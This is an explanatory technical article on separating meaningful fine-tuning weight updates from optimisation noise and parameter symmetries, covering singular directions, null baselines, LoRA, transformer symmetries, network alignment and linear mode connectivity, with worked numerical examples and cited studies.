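# Telling meaningful weight changes from optimisation noise and parameter symmetries

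## What a weight update contains and what a null baseline is

A neural network computes with weights, numbers that stand in matrices and multiply whatever enters a layer to give what leaves it. Training changes these numbers. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that somebody has already trained, the base model, on a smaller and more particular set of data: instructions with good answers, say, or Python code. Take one weight matrix after fine-tuning, subtract the same matrix as it stood before, and the difference is the weight update:

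ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

Developers often release a base model and a fine-tuned version of it without the training data. The difference between the two models' weights, ΔW, is then the most direct trace of the fine-tuning. Part of ΔW reflects what the model learned from the data. Another part, called optimisation noise, depends on accidents of the run, such as the order of the examples, and differs when someone repeats the training with another seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). Rounding also affects ΔW. Many checkpoints store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant bits, in which neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a smaller change to such a weight may vanish or be rounded up to a full step. ΔW also includes movement along parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function exactly as it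 was.

Researchers cannot tell from a single ΔW how large each share is. They have to compare it with a baseline, which first requires a way to split an update into its components.

### Singular directions

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u (both vectors of length 1) and a strength σ, the singular value. For an input x, the piece scales the part of x along v by σ and outputs it along u, contributing σ(v·x)u.

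A toy update with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 9) and the input (1, −1) to (3, −1). The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, so they are the singular directions of this matrix. Scaled to length 1, the first pair is v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and u₁ = (0.32, 0.95), with σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71. The second is v₂ = (0.71, −0.71) and u₂ = (0.95, −0.32), with σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. The first piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The second, σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ, has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the two sum to the original update.

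Textbooks call the v's right singular vectors and the u's left singular vectors, after their places in the formula ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ. "Input direction" and "output direction" are easier to keep straight, and Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, use them in this sense. (The labels assume that the layer computes W times x. Software that stores the transposed matrix swaps them.)

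The energy of an update, also called its squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Here the squared entries give 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50 and the squared singular values give 45 + 5 = 50, so the first direction holds 90% of the energy. Real updates spread their energy over hundreds of directions, and summary measures such as stable rank, the energy divided by σ₁², describe how uneven the spread is.

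Flipping the signs of u₁ and v₁ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so comparisons ignore the sign. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny disturbance can rotate their singular directions into one another, while the plane they span hardly moves. This is one reason researchers often compare the top k directions as a group.

### Comparing two updates

The crudest comparison treats each update as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. This is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two Frobenius norms. A cosine of 1 means the updates are the same up to scale, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine is high only when the updates agree on both the input side and the output side. For example, the first piece of the toy update has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). A matrix with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (4.5,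 −4.5) has the same output direction, (0.32, 0.95), but the cosine between the two is zero because their input directions are perpendicular.

Principal angles compare one side at a time. Given two k-dimensional subspaces, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle that remains among directions perpendicular to the pair just used, and so on until there are k of them. Subspace overlap condenses the k angles into one number. Put the top k left singular vectors of one update into the columns of a matrix U_A, do the same for the other update with U_B, and compute

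overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖²_F / k

which is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. The formula works equally well on input directions, so a reported overlap means little until one knows the side. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses right singular vectors, while *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of adapters trained on single documents, uses left ones.

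Unrelated subspaces also overlap a little. A random unit vector in m dimensions has, on average, a squared component of 1/m along any fixed direction, so a k-dimensional subspace captures k/m of its squared length on average. The overlap between two random k-dimensional subspaces averages this fraction over the k basis vectors of one of them, so its expected value is also k/m. For two 16-dimensional subspaces of an 896-dimensional space, that is 16/896, or about 0.018.

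Many of the matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small language model studied in Altaf (2026), *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, have those dimensions. Averaged over all the matrices in the study, though, the random value is 0.04, because some matrices in the attention layers have only 128 output dimensions, which gives them a random overlap of 16/128 = 0.125. In very small spaces, even a large overlap can be below the random value. Two planes at right angles in three-dimensional space share a line, so their overlap is 0.5, but the random value for planes is 2/3. By contrast, *Mostly Reading* reports an overlap of 0.155 between adapters, which looks small but is about three times the random value for the matrices concerned.

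### LoRA, and what a seed controls

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. The update, ΔW, is the product BA times a constant. The inner dimension shared by B and A, called the rank r, is small, so ΔW has at most r nonzero singular values. A starts as random Gaussian numbers and B as zeros, so the update is zero when training begins.

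The thin matrices B and A can change without changing any output. For any invertible r×r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) concludes that a cosine between the A matrices of two runs, or between their B matrices, can therefore mislead. A meaningful comparison uses the product BA or the subspace that a factor spans.

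In full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, all runs start from the same checkpoint, so the random seed determines less than it does in training from scratch. It sets the order of the data and which units dropout switches off during training. It also sets any random changes to the examples and the initial values of any layer added to the base model. In LoRA, the seed also sets the initial values of A. This matters because the input directions of ΔW all lie in the row space of A, so if A changes little during training, the seed largely determines those directions.

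Papers differ in what they change with a new seed. Altaf's second-seed runs also use a different sample of the data, so any disagreement between a pair of runs combines the effects of the seed and the data sample.

Even with a fixed seed, results can vary between training runs. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions matters. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) is 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from one run to the next. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, lists four implementations of attention, three of which have a non-deterministic backward pass by default. The backward pass computes the gradients used to update the weights, so this variation affects the weights too. Users can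 switch on deterministic versions of many operations, though these are often slower. Even then, results can differ between types of GPU, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

These differences can grow. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small graph network 1,000 times with non-deterministic operations produced 1,000 different sets of weights. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one weight of an image classifier by a single bit before training and held everything else fixed. The final accuracy varied about as much as it did with a new random initialisation. They trained small networks from scratch, so the effect may not be the same size in fine-tuning.

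One result hints that runs with the same seed sometimes vary about as much as runs with different seeds. In LoRA runs on the language model phi-1.5, *AQLoRA* (2026) reports a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.24 points over three runs with the same seed, against 0.25 over six runs with different seeds. Three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, and the result measures accuracy rather than weights. Still, anyone who trains with two seeds and gets two different updates cannot attribute the difference to the seed without repeating one seed or enforcing determinism.

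### Null baselines and four claims

A measurement of a weight update is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A null baseline provides a comparison. It is the value the same measurement takes when the effect of interest is absent and everything else is as similar as possible.

*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) scores how far the dominant directions of a pretrained matrix survive fine-tuning in models built for Earth-observation data. For attention matrices, the score averages 0.388. Any sufficiently large change would disturb those directions, so the study also replaces each ΔW with a random Gaussian matrix scaled to the same Frobenius norm and repeats the measurement over 20 draws. The score rises to 0.667 with these random updates, which means that fine-tuning disturbs the dominant directions more than the size of the update accounts for. One model, Presto, is an exception. Its matrices are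 only 128 wide and the measurement uses 32 directions, a quarter of the whole space, which makes it hard to distinguish a dominant subspace from the rest.

Comparing an update with a random matrix of equal norm rules out only size as the explanation for a prominent direction. People who find such a direction usually want to claim more, and it is easy to confuse four claims: that the direction is strong, that it recurs, that it is specific to this data, and that it affects behaviour. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, so the baseline for testing a claim has to reproduce the case where that claim is false.

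Even a matrix of pure noise has a top singular direction, so calling a direction "strong" should mean that its singular value, or its share of the energy, exceeds what a random matrix of the same shape and energy would give. Altaf calls exceeding this baseline "necessary but not sufficient", since the difference between any two trained matrices also exceeds it.

Testing for recurrence takes at least two runs, and the first baseline for their overlap is k/m. LoRA needs another baseline because, if two adapters receive the same gradient while their A matrices stay near independent random starts, LoRA's construction determines the expected cosine. With plain gradient steps, it is roughly r divided by the number of input dimensions. *Mostly Reading* therefore gives the cosine its own reference value. A cosine near zero may show only that the two A matrices started in different places. In *Scaling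 Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which adapts models to predict brain responses, updates from different seeds had a cosine of 0.026, yet the changes they made to the predictions correlated at 0.934. Anyone claiming recurrence therefore has to say whether they mean in the weights or in the function.

A direction can be strong and appear with every seed without depending on the content of the data, because training on almost any text might have produced it. Showing that it is specific to the content requires a matched control, which is a run with the same base model, optimiser and amount of training on data without the content of interest. The amount of training is hard to match. Altaf gave instruction data and Python code the same number of tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes), but because Python files are long, the code runs took about 700 optimiser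 steps, compared with about 1,850 for the instruction runs. A further code run matched the number of steps but needed roughly two and a half times as many tokens, so no single control matched both.

The weights alone can't show whether a direction affects behaviour. The toy update acts along v₁ only on inputs that have some component along v₁. If every vector that reached the layer pointed along (1, −1), the direction with 90% of the energy would contribute nothing, and the weaker direction would account for the update's entire effect. Testing a direction's effect therefore requires removing it from the model, or adding it, and measuring what changes. The fitting baseline is the same intervention with a random direction of equal size, because even a random change can damage a model. When Altaf added a random update to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training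 update, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

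## Two networks trained from scratch: permutation, scaling and rotation symmetries

Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights usually reach similar accuracy, but their weights look unrelated. Parameter symmetries account for part of the difference. If one network is a copy of the other with its hidden units in a different order, the difference between their weight matrices is large, even though both networks produce the same output for every input.

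### Permuting and rescaling hidden units

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂η(W₁x). Each row of W₁ holds the input weights of one hidden unit, the activation function η acts on each unit separately, and each column of W₂ holds one unit's output weights. Swapping two rows of W₁ makes two units trade places. Swapping the matching columns of W₂ as well reunites each unit with its own output weights, so the output stays the same. For any reordering, written as a permutation matrix P,

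W₂Pᵀη(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPη(W₁x) = W₂η(W₁x)

The first step works because η applies the same function to every unit, and the second works because PᵀP is the identity. A layer with 512 hidden units has 512! orderings, which is more than 10¹¹⁶⁶, and the network computes the same function under all of them.

Common random initialisations favour no ordering of the hidden units, and gradient-based training updates a reordered network in the same way as the original. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that independent runs therefore end up with different orderings. Reordering does not change the singular values or input directions of W₁, but it shuffles the entries of every output direction. Two runs could therefore learn the same function and still have an output-side subspace overlap near the random value k/m.

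Networks with ReLU activations have a second symmetry. ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's input weights by c and dividing its output weights by c therefore doesn't change the network's function.

For example, suppose a ReLU unit has input weights (3, 4) and output weight 2. Doubling the input weights and halving the output weight gives (6, 8) and 1. On the input (1, 1), the original unit contributes 7 × 2 = 14 and the new one contributes 14 × 1 = 14. On (1, −1), both contribute zero.

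The first layer's update is (3, 4) in this unit's row and zero everywhere else. It has norm 5 and rank one, so all its energy is in a single singular direction, with input direction (0.6, 0.8). Even so, no output has changed, because the second layer's update of −1 cancels its effect.

An experimenter who studies one matrix at a time will miss the cancellation. Removing the first layer's update while keeping the second's would halve the unit's contribution, so the experimenter might conclude that the direction matters a great deal. It does matter in the edited network, but the complete update did not change the network's output.

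### Rotations in attention, and what modern transformers keep

Transformers, the architecture used in current language models, move information between positions in a text with attention heads. A head computes a query W_Q x at one position and a key W_K y at another, and their dot product determines the attention weight the first position gives to the second. The head then averages the values W_V y using these attention weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O.

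Rotating queries and keys by the same rotation R leaves every dot product unchanged: (RW_Q x)·(RW_K y) = (W_Q x)·(W_K y). Rotating the values by R also has no effect if W_O Rᵀ replaces W_O, since W_O RᵀRW_V = W_O W_V. The rotations still cancel after the values are averaged, because rotating an average gives the same result as averaging the rotated vectors.

Any invertible matrix, not only a rotation, can transform the values if its inverse is applied to W_O, or the queries if its inverse transpose is applied to the keys. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that, for almost all weights, these changes and reordering the heads are the only symmetries of a plain attention layer.

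Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which remove most of the query-key symmetry. RoPE splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score then depends on (W_Q x)ᵀR(τ)W_K y, where R(τ) is the net rotation for two tokens a distance τ apart.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which query and key symmetries remain under RoPE. Suppose Λ multiplies the queries and Λ′ the keys. All scores stay the same only if ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ. At τ = 0, R(τ) is the identity, so Λ′ must be the inverse transpose of Λ, as in plain attention. At other distances, Λ′ must also commute with R(τ), meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Rotating or scaling a pair of coordinates within its own plane commutes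 with R(τ), but mixing two pairs that rotate at different speeds does not. Each pair therefore keeps one free angle and one free scale. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs, so its query and key symmetry has 128 free numbers, compared with 128² = 16,384 without RoPE.

Some models also normalise queries and keys and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), this generally leaves a sign flip as the only symmetry for each pair.

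RoPE does not change the values, so it leaves the value-output symmetry intact. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses these rotations to compress models, adds that in grouped-query attention, query heads that share one set of keys and values must also share the value rotation.

Many recent transformers replace the simple hidden layer above with a gated layer, which computes σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, and passes the result through W_down. *GaugeQuant* explains that a general rotation of the hidden coordinates changes the layer's output because both σ and the multiplication act on each coordinate separately. Permuting the hidden units still preserves the output if all three matrices are reordered in the same way. The usual σ, SiLU, does not scale as ReLU does, so rescaling a unit's row of W_gate can't be undone in W_down. But the layer's output is linear in W_up,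 so multiplying a unit's row of W_up by c and dividing its column of W_down by c leaves the output unchanged. The example with (3, 4) and 2 therefore also applies to current language models with gated layers, with the update in W_up and W_down.

Another rotation symmetry acts on the whole network through the residual stream, a running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output. Later layers read from the stream through a normalisation step. A common choice, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square, which rotation doesn't change. We can therefore apply an orthogonal matrix O (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) to the entire stream without changing the network's output, if we multiply O into every matrix that writes to the stream and Oᵀ into every matrix that reads from it. RMSNorm's learned gains scale individual coordinates, so we must first fold them into the matrices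 that follow. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) shows that LayerNorm, an older normalisation, can be rewritten as RMSNorm by moving its centring and scaling steps into neighbouring matrices.

### Why weights still move along symmetry directions

A continuous symmetry traces out a curve or surface in weight space, called an orbit, on which the loss is constant. The slope of the loss along the orbit is therefore zero. The slope in any direction is the dot product of the gradient with that direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive this in *Neural Mechanics* for several symmetries of common networks, including ReLU rescaling.

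The ReLU unit's orbit consists of the input weights (3c, 4c) with the output weight 2/c. At c = 1, the original unit, the orbit runs in the direction (3, 4, −2). Suppose the input is (1, 1), the target is 10 and the loss is half the squared error. The output is 14, so the error is 4. The gradient is 4 × 2 × (1, 1) = (8, 8) for the input weights and 4 × 7 = 28 for the output weight. The dot product of the full gradient (8, 8, 28) with (3, 4, −2) is 24 + 32 − 56 = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit there.

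If training took infinitely small steps, it would conserve a quantity for each such symmetry. For ReLU rescaling, this quantity is the squared norm of the input weights minus the squared norm of the output weights, which here is 25 − 4 = 21. For the rescaled copy it is 100 − 1 = 99, so this idealised training could never turn one into the other.

Gradient descent takes straight steps of finite length, and a straight step perpendicular to a curved orbit changes the conserved value slightly. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes it from 21 to about 20.934. Halving the learning rate cuts the change per step to a quarter, from 0.066 to 0.016. Training then needs twice as many steps to travel the same distance, so the total drift halves. The drift approaches zero as the steps shrink.

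By contrast, Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, however large or small its gradient. In the example, the conserved quantity falls by 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.01 and by 0.05 at 0.005. The drift per step shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so the total drift stays about the same. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds the same contrast in the two factors of a LoRA update.

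*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) searched for quantities that an idealised, continuous version of Adam conserves. It found none for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when every matrix is a single number. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that Adam breaks a rotation symmetry at its first step, including in modern architectures, while some other optimisers preserve it. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so reordering the units doesn't affect which function it learns, but a rotation can because it mixes coordinates. Two starting points that compute the same function in different bases can therefore lead Adam to different functions.

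Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, also moves them along orbits. It penalises the sum of squared weights, which varies along the ReLU unit's orbit. The sum is 29 for the original weights, 101 for the rescaled copy and 20 at the minimum, where both layers have norm √10 ≈ 3.16. Since the loss is constant along the orbit, weight decay pulls the unit towards this balanced point. Kunin and colleagues derived equations for how such quantities change under weight decay, momentum and finite learning rates, and checked them on VGG-16, an image classifier.

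### Aligning independent networks

If symmetries explain most of the difference between two independently trained networks, undoing them should bring the weights close together. The usual test is to measure the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if two networks are wide enough, some permutation of one network's units will, with high probability, make the barrier between them small (as restated by Ito, Yamada and colleagues in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, 2025). *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gave the conjecture strong support. One of its methods, weight matching, looks for the permutations that minimise the distance between the two sets of weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this method reduced the barrier between two wide ResNets (a family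 of image classifiers) to zero.

The ResNet-20 networks were 32 times their normal width. Networks of normal width still had a loss barrier between them. *Git Re-Basin* suggests that either the search missed the right permutations or narrow networks have other symmetries that permutations cannot undo.

Rescaling is one candidate. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove that it can put an arbitrarily high barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Averaging the weights of the ReLU unit and its rescaled copy gives incoming weights of (4.5, 6) and an outgoing weight of 1.5. For the input (1, 1), the averaged unit outputs 15.75, while the two original units both output 14. With a scale factor of 100 instead of 2, the averaged unit outputs 357. A barrier between two networks therefore doesn't prove that they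 behave differently. However, Zhao and colleagues' proof relies on very large weights, and they suggest that ordinary training may reach only a small part of each orbit.

Theus and colleagues took the other symmetries of transformers into account. They distinguish four classes, each wider than the one before:

- Permutations apply to hidden units with activations such as GELU.
- Semi-permutations also allow splitting. One attention head can become two that share its output weights in proportions α and 1 − α.
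- Orthogonal maps apply to the residual stream.
- General invertible maps apply to the query-key and value-output pairs within a head.

Their method estimates a permutation for the hidden units of each layer, a matching of the heads and one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream. It matches heads by comparing the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which the invertible maps do not change, so it does not search for those maps. This suffices for the models in the study, but in models with RoPE, W_QᵀW_K does not determine the attention scores at every distance.

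They tried three ways of finding the alignment. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same data. Weight matching uses only the weights and, for the residual stream, computes the best orthogonal matrix directly from an SVD. Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution, then trains the alignment to lower the loss of networks about halfway along the line.

The tests used small models: vision transformers with six layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four seeds, and two six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2, trained on books. Theus and colleagues measured these barriers on test data:

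| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, only permutations on the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with orthogonal maps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so a barrier of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 means the unaligned average has lost most of what the two networks learned. The last two rows differ only in how the method aligns the residual stream, and they show that permutations alone do not remove the barrier.

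The language models still have a barrier of 0.41. Tran and colleagues object that the method does not account for the symmetries inside each head, which may explain some of the barrier. The rest could be a real difference between the two models, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Learned matching has an advantage because it trains on nearly the same quantity that the barrier measures. But its transformations don't change either endpoint's function, so a zero barrier on test data still shows that a straight low-loss path exists. When learned matching started from weight matching, the barrier vanished within one or two passes through the data, but without that start it was still positive after 15. A variant with "soft" permutations, which blend several units, often improved the halfway network. However, it generally changed the aligned endpoint's function,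 so the comparison was no longer between the original models.

The orthogonal matrices found by weight matching had rotation angles spread almost evenly around the circle, and learned matching then adjusted them only slightly. The residual streams of two independent runs therefore seem to use unrelated coordinates. If so, raw singular directions on the residual-stream side would overlap at roughly chance level between the runs, even if the networks had learned the same things.

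Aligning first solves this problem, but searching over rotations also makes unrelated matrices look similar. For two large square matrices of independent Gaussian numbers, rotating one of them, on one side, to fit the other as well as possible raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to about 0.75. A single rotation fitted to 100 such pairs at once can fit much less of the noise, and the cosine stays below 0.1. Similarity measured after alignment therefore needs to be compared with that of unrelated matrices aligned in the same way.

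### Symmetries that depend on the data

An exact symmetry preserves the output for every possible input, but a network receives only some inputs. Bürgin and colleagues studied what happens when the architecture rules out exact permutation symmetry. Their layers have effective weights F + D ⊙ W, where the architecture fixes F and D and only W is trainable. In one design, some of each unit's input weights are frozen and the others are free. If every unit has a different pattern of frozen weights, no reordering of the units preserves the function exactly.

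Units with different frozen weights can remain interchangeable in practice. If the design freezes a unit's weight for one pixel at zero, the unit can recover the missing information from neighbouring pixels, which are usually similar. Bürgin and colleagues show that if the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, such units can often compute exactly the same functions on those inputs. The units then differ only in how large their trainable weights must be, which matters because training tends to keep weights small.

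Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 agreed with this. When the frozen weights were zero, the barrier between independent runs was high, and permuting the units lowered it about as much as it did for ordinary networks. Freezing weights at zero had formally removed the permutation symmetry, but the networks still behaved as if they had it. When the frozen weights were large random numbers, independent runs of simple networks connected without alignment, and those of ResNets did so to some degree. Large frozen weights make each feature much easier for one particular unit to represent, so every run tends to assign the features in the same way. They also restrict what the network can learn.

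The data affected the results as much as the architecture did. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units and large frozen weights on artificial data of varying dimension. Halfway between the weights of two runs, accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points with 2-dimensional data, 15.7 with 8 dimensions and 6.1 with 32. Each figure averages only two pairs of networks, but the trend matches the theory. In two dimensions, 64 units can't differ much from one another, so many of them can swap roles with almost no effect.

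Removing every exact symmetry from a comparison can still leave differences that don't affect behaviour, such as those that act only on inputs that never occur.

### Very wide networks connect without alignment

Ito and colleagues, whom Bürgin and colleagues cite, averaged the weights of independently trained image classifiers without aligning them. As the networks became wider, the averaged network's accuracy rose until it nearly matched that of the originals. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the accuracy barrier was 2.7 percentage points without permutation and 5.1 with the permutation from weight matching. The standard deviations, 1.5 and 2.9 points over three merges, are too large to conclude that permutation raised the barrier. Accuracy also stayed high when they applied random permutations before averaging.

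The loss barrier came close to zero only after Ito and colleagues rescaled the output. They found that in wide networks, each layer of the averaged network produces roughly the sum of the two networks' outputs at that layer, halved once for every layer so far. After four layers, the output is about (f_A + f_B)/16. The predicted class is the same as for an ensemble that adds the two networks' outputs, but the scores are so small that the network's confidence appears very low. Multiplying the scores by a constant, which they chose using a fifth of the test data, restores the confidence.

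This pattern requires the cross terms between the two networks to nearly vanish. These terms, such as W_A acting on the activations of network B, arise because the averaged layer applies (W_A + W_B)/2 to a mixture of both networks' activations. Ito and colleagues attribute the small cross terms to the low rank of the weight matrices, because two low-rank matrices in a wide layer can use almost entirely separate directions. With weaker weight decay, the rank rises and the effect disappears.

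Two networks can therefore have a low barrier between them whether they share most of their directions or hardly any. Width is unlikely to explain the results of Theus and colleagues, because their transformers were small and had high barriers before alignment. But showing that directions recur requires measuring the directions themselves.

### What a common base model fixes

Fine-tuned versions of one base model start with the same ordering of hidden units and heads, and the same coordinates in the residual stream. Fine-tuning is unlikely to change the ordering. For two units to swap places, each unit's row of weights would have to become the other's. If the rows are unrelated and have equal norms, each would have to change by about 1.4 times its norm, which is impossible with an update that is small compared with the weights. One can therefore compare the updates of two such models entry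 by entry or direction by direction, without aligning them first.

The advantage is lost when the base models differ. If the second base is a copy of the first with its hidden units reordered by P, the same learned update is ΔW in the first and PΔW in the second.

Starting from a common base also does not prevent drift along continuous orbits, because Adam and weight decay act during fine-tuning as they do in training from scratch. Some of this drift can recur across runs, since weight decay pulls every run from the same base towards the same balanced points, whatever the seed. Two updates could therefore share a component that has no effect on the output. A matched control with the same optimiser settings contains this component, unlike a random matrix. For the value and output matrices, one can also avoid the problem by comparing the change in the product W_O W_V, which is the same whatever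 coordinates the head uses.

Finally, the base model fixes coordinates only for the parts it already contains, so it does not fix them for a new output layer or the matrix A of a LoRA adapter.

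## Two fine-tunes of one base model: linear mode connectivity

If two fine-tunes of a base model W have updates ΔW_A and ΔW_B, the points on the straight line between them are W + (1 − α)ΔW_A + αΔW_B, with α between 0 and 1. The midpoint is the base model plus the average of the two updates. Researchers measure the loss at several points along this line to test whether the two runs ended in the same region of weight space.

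### The loss barrier

The loss barrier is the largest gap between the measured loss and a straight-line interpolation of the two endpoint losses:

barrier = max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of { L((1 − α)W_A + αW_B) − [(1 − α)L(W_A) + αL(W_B)] }

Suppose the endpoints have losses of 0.40 and 0.50, and the measured losses a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between them are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.60. Linear interpolation between the endpoint losses gives 0.425, 0.45 and 0.475 at those points, so the gaps are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125, and the barrier is the largest gap, 0.25. If the measured losses were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.46, they would all lie below the interpolated values and the barrier would be zero. Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected.

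Some papers subtract the plain average of the endpoint losses. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define the barrier this way for endpoints with about the same loss. When the endpoint losses differ, the two formulas can give different results. If the loss rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.6 along the line, the interpolated formula gives a barrier of zero, but subtracting the average gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), which compares optimisers on small GPT-2 models, uses the interpolated formula with validation loss.

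### How early in training the outcome settles

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced instability analysis. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained each to the end with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the barrier between the finished copies in error rate rather than loss. They counted a network as stable from step k if the barrier, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders, was below 2 percentage points.

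When the copies separated at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet, the smallest. All the networks became stable later, as measured on test data:

| Network | Training data | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
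| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, regardless of k, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. The ImageNet networks gave different results when measured on training data. ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split point they tried.

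*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and again found that the loss along the path was lower when the runs split later. It also found that, for late splits, the curvature of the loss varied more along the path than the loss itself did, so two runs can be linearly connected even when the landscape between them is not uniform.

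### Why fine-tunes usually stay connected

Fine-tuning two copies of a base model resembles instability analysis with a very late split, except that the data also change at the split. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this case by fine-tuning classifiers pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick drawings from the DomainNet collection. They generally found no barrier between two models fine-tuned on the same data, and some points between them did slightly better than either fine-tuned model. Networks trained on the same data from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same weights.

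On the DomainNet photographs, two fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space, at 193 units apart compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. If the loss along the line between two networks never curves downward more sharply than some value M, the barrier between them is at most Md²/8, where d is their distance apart. With the same M, this limit would be about 18 times lower for the fine-tuned pair. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses a bound that depends on distance in the same way to explain why a shared pretrained start is so important for averaging models. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that large language models have many more parameters than they need, which may also favour connectivity, but it does not guarantee that any two fine-tuned checkpoints can be averaged safely.

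Neyshabur and colleagues' distances also allow a rough estimate of how similar the updates were. For the photographs, a fine-tuned network was 164.83 from the base and 193.45 from the other fine-tune. If both updates had the same length, the cosine between them was

1 − 193.45² / (2 × 164.83²) ≈ 0.31

The same calculation gives cosines of 0.36 for clip art, 0.37 for drawings and 0.64 for X-rays. Suppose each update is the sum of a common part and a seed-specific part, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine is then the common part's share of the update's squared length, so roughly two thirds of the squared length of each DomainNet update changed with the seed, yet the runs stayed connected. The common part may include drift from weight decay as well as learning from the images. At the midpoint between two runs, the common part is unchanged and the squared length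 of the seed-specific part is halved.

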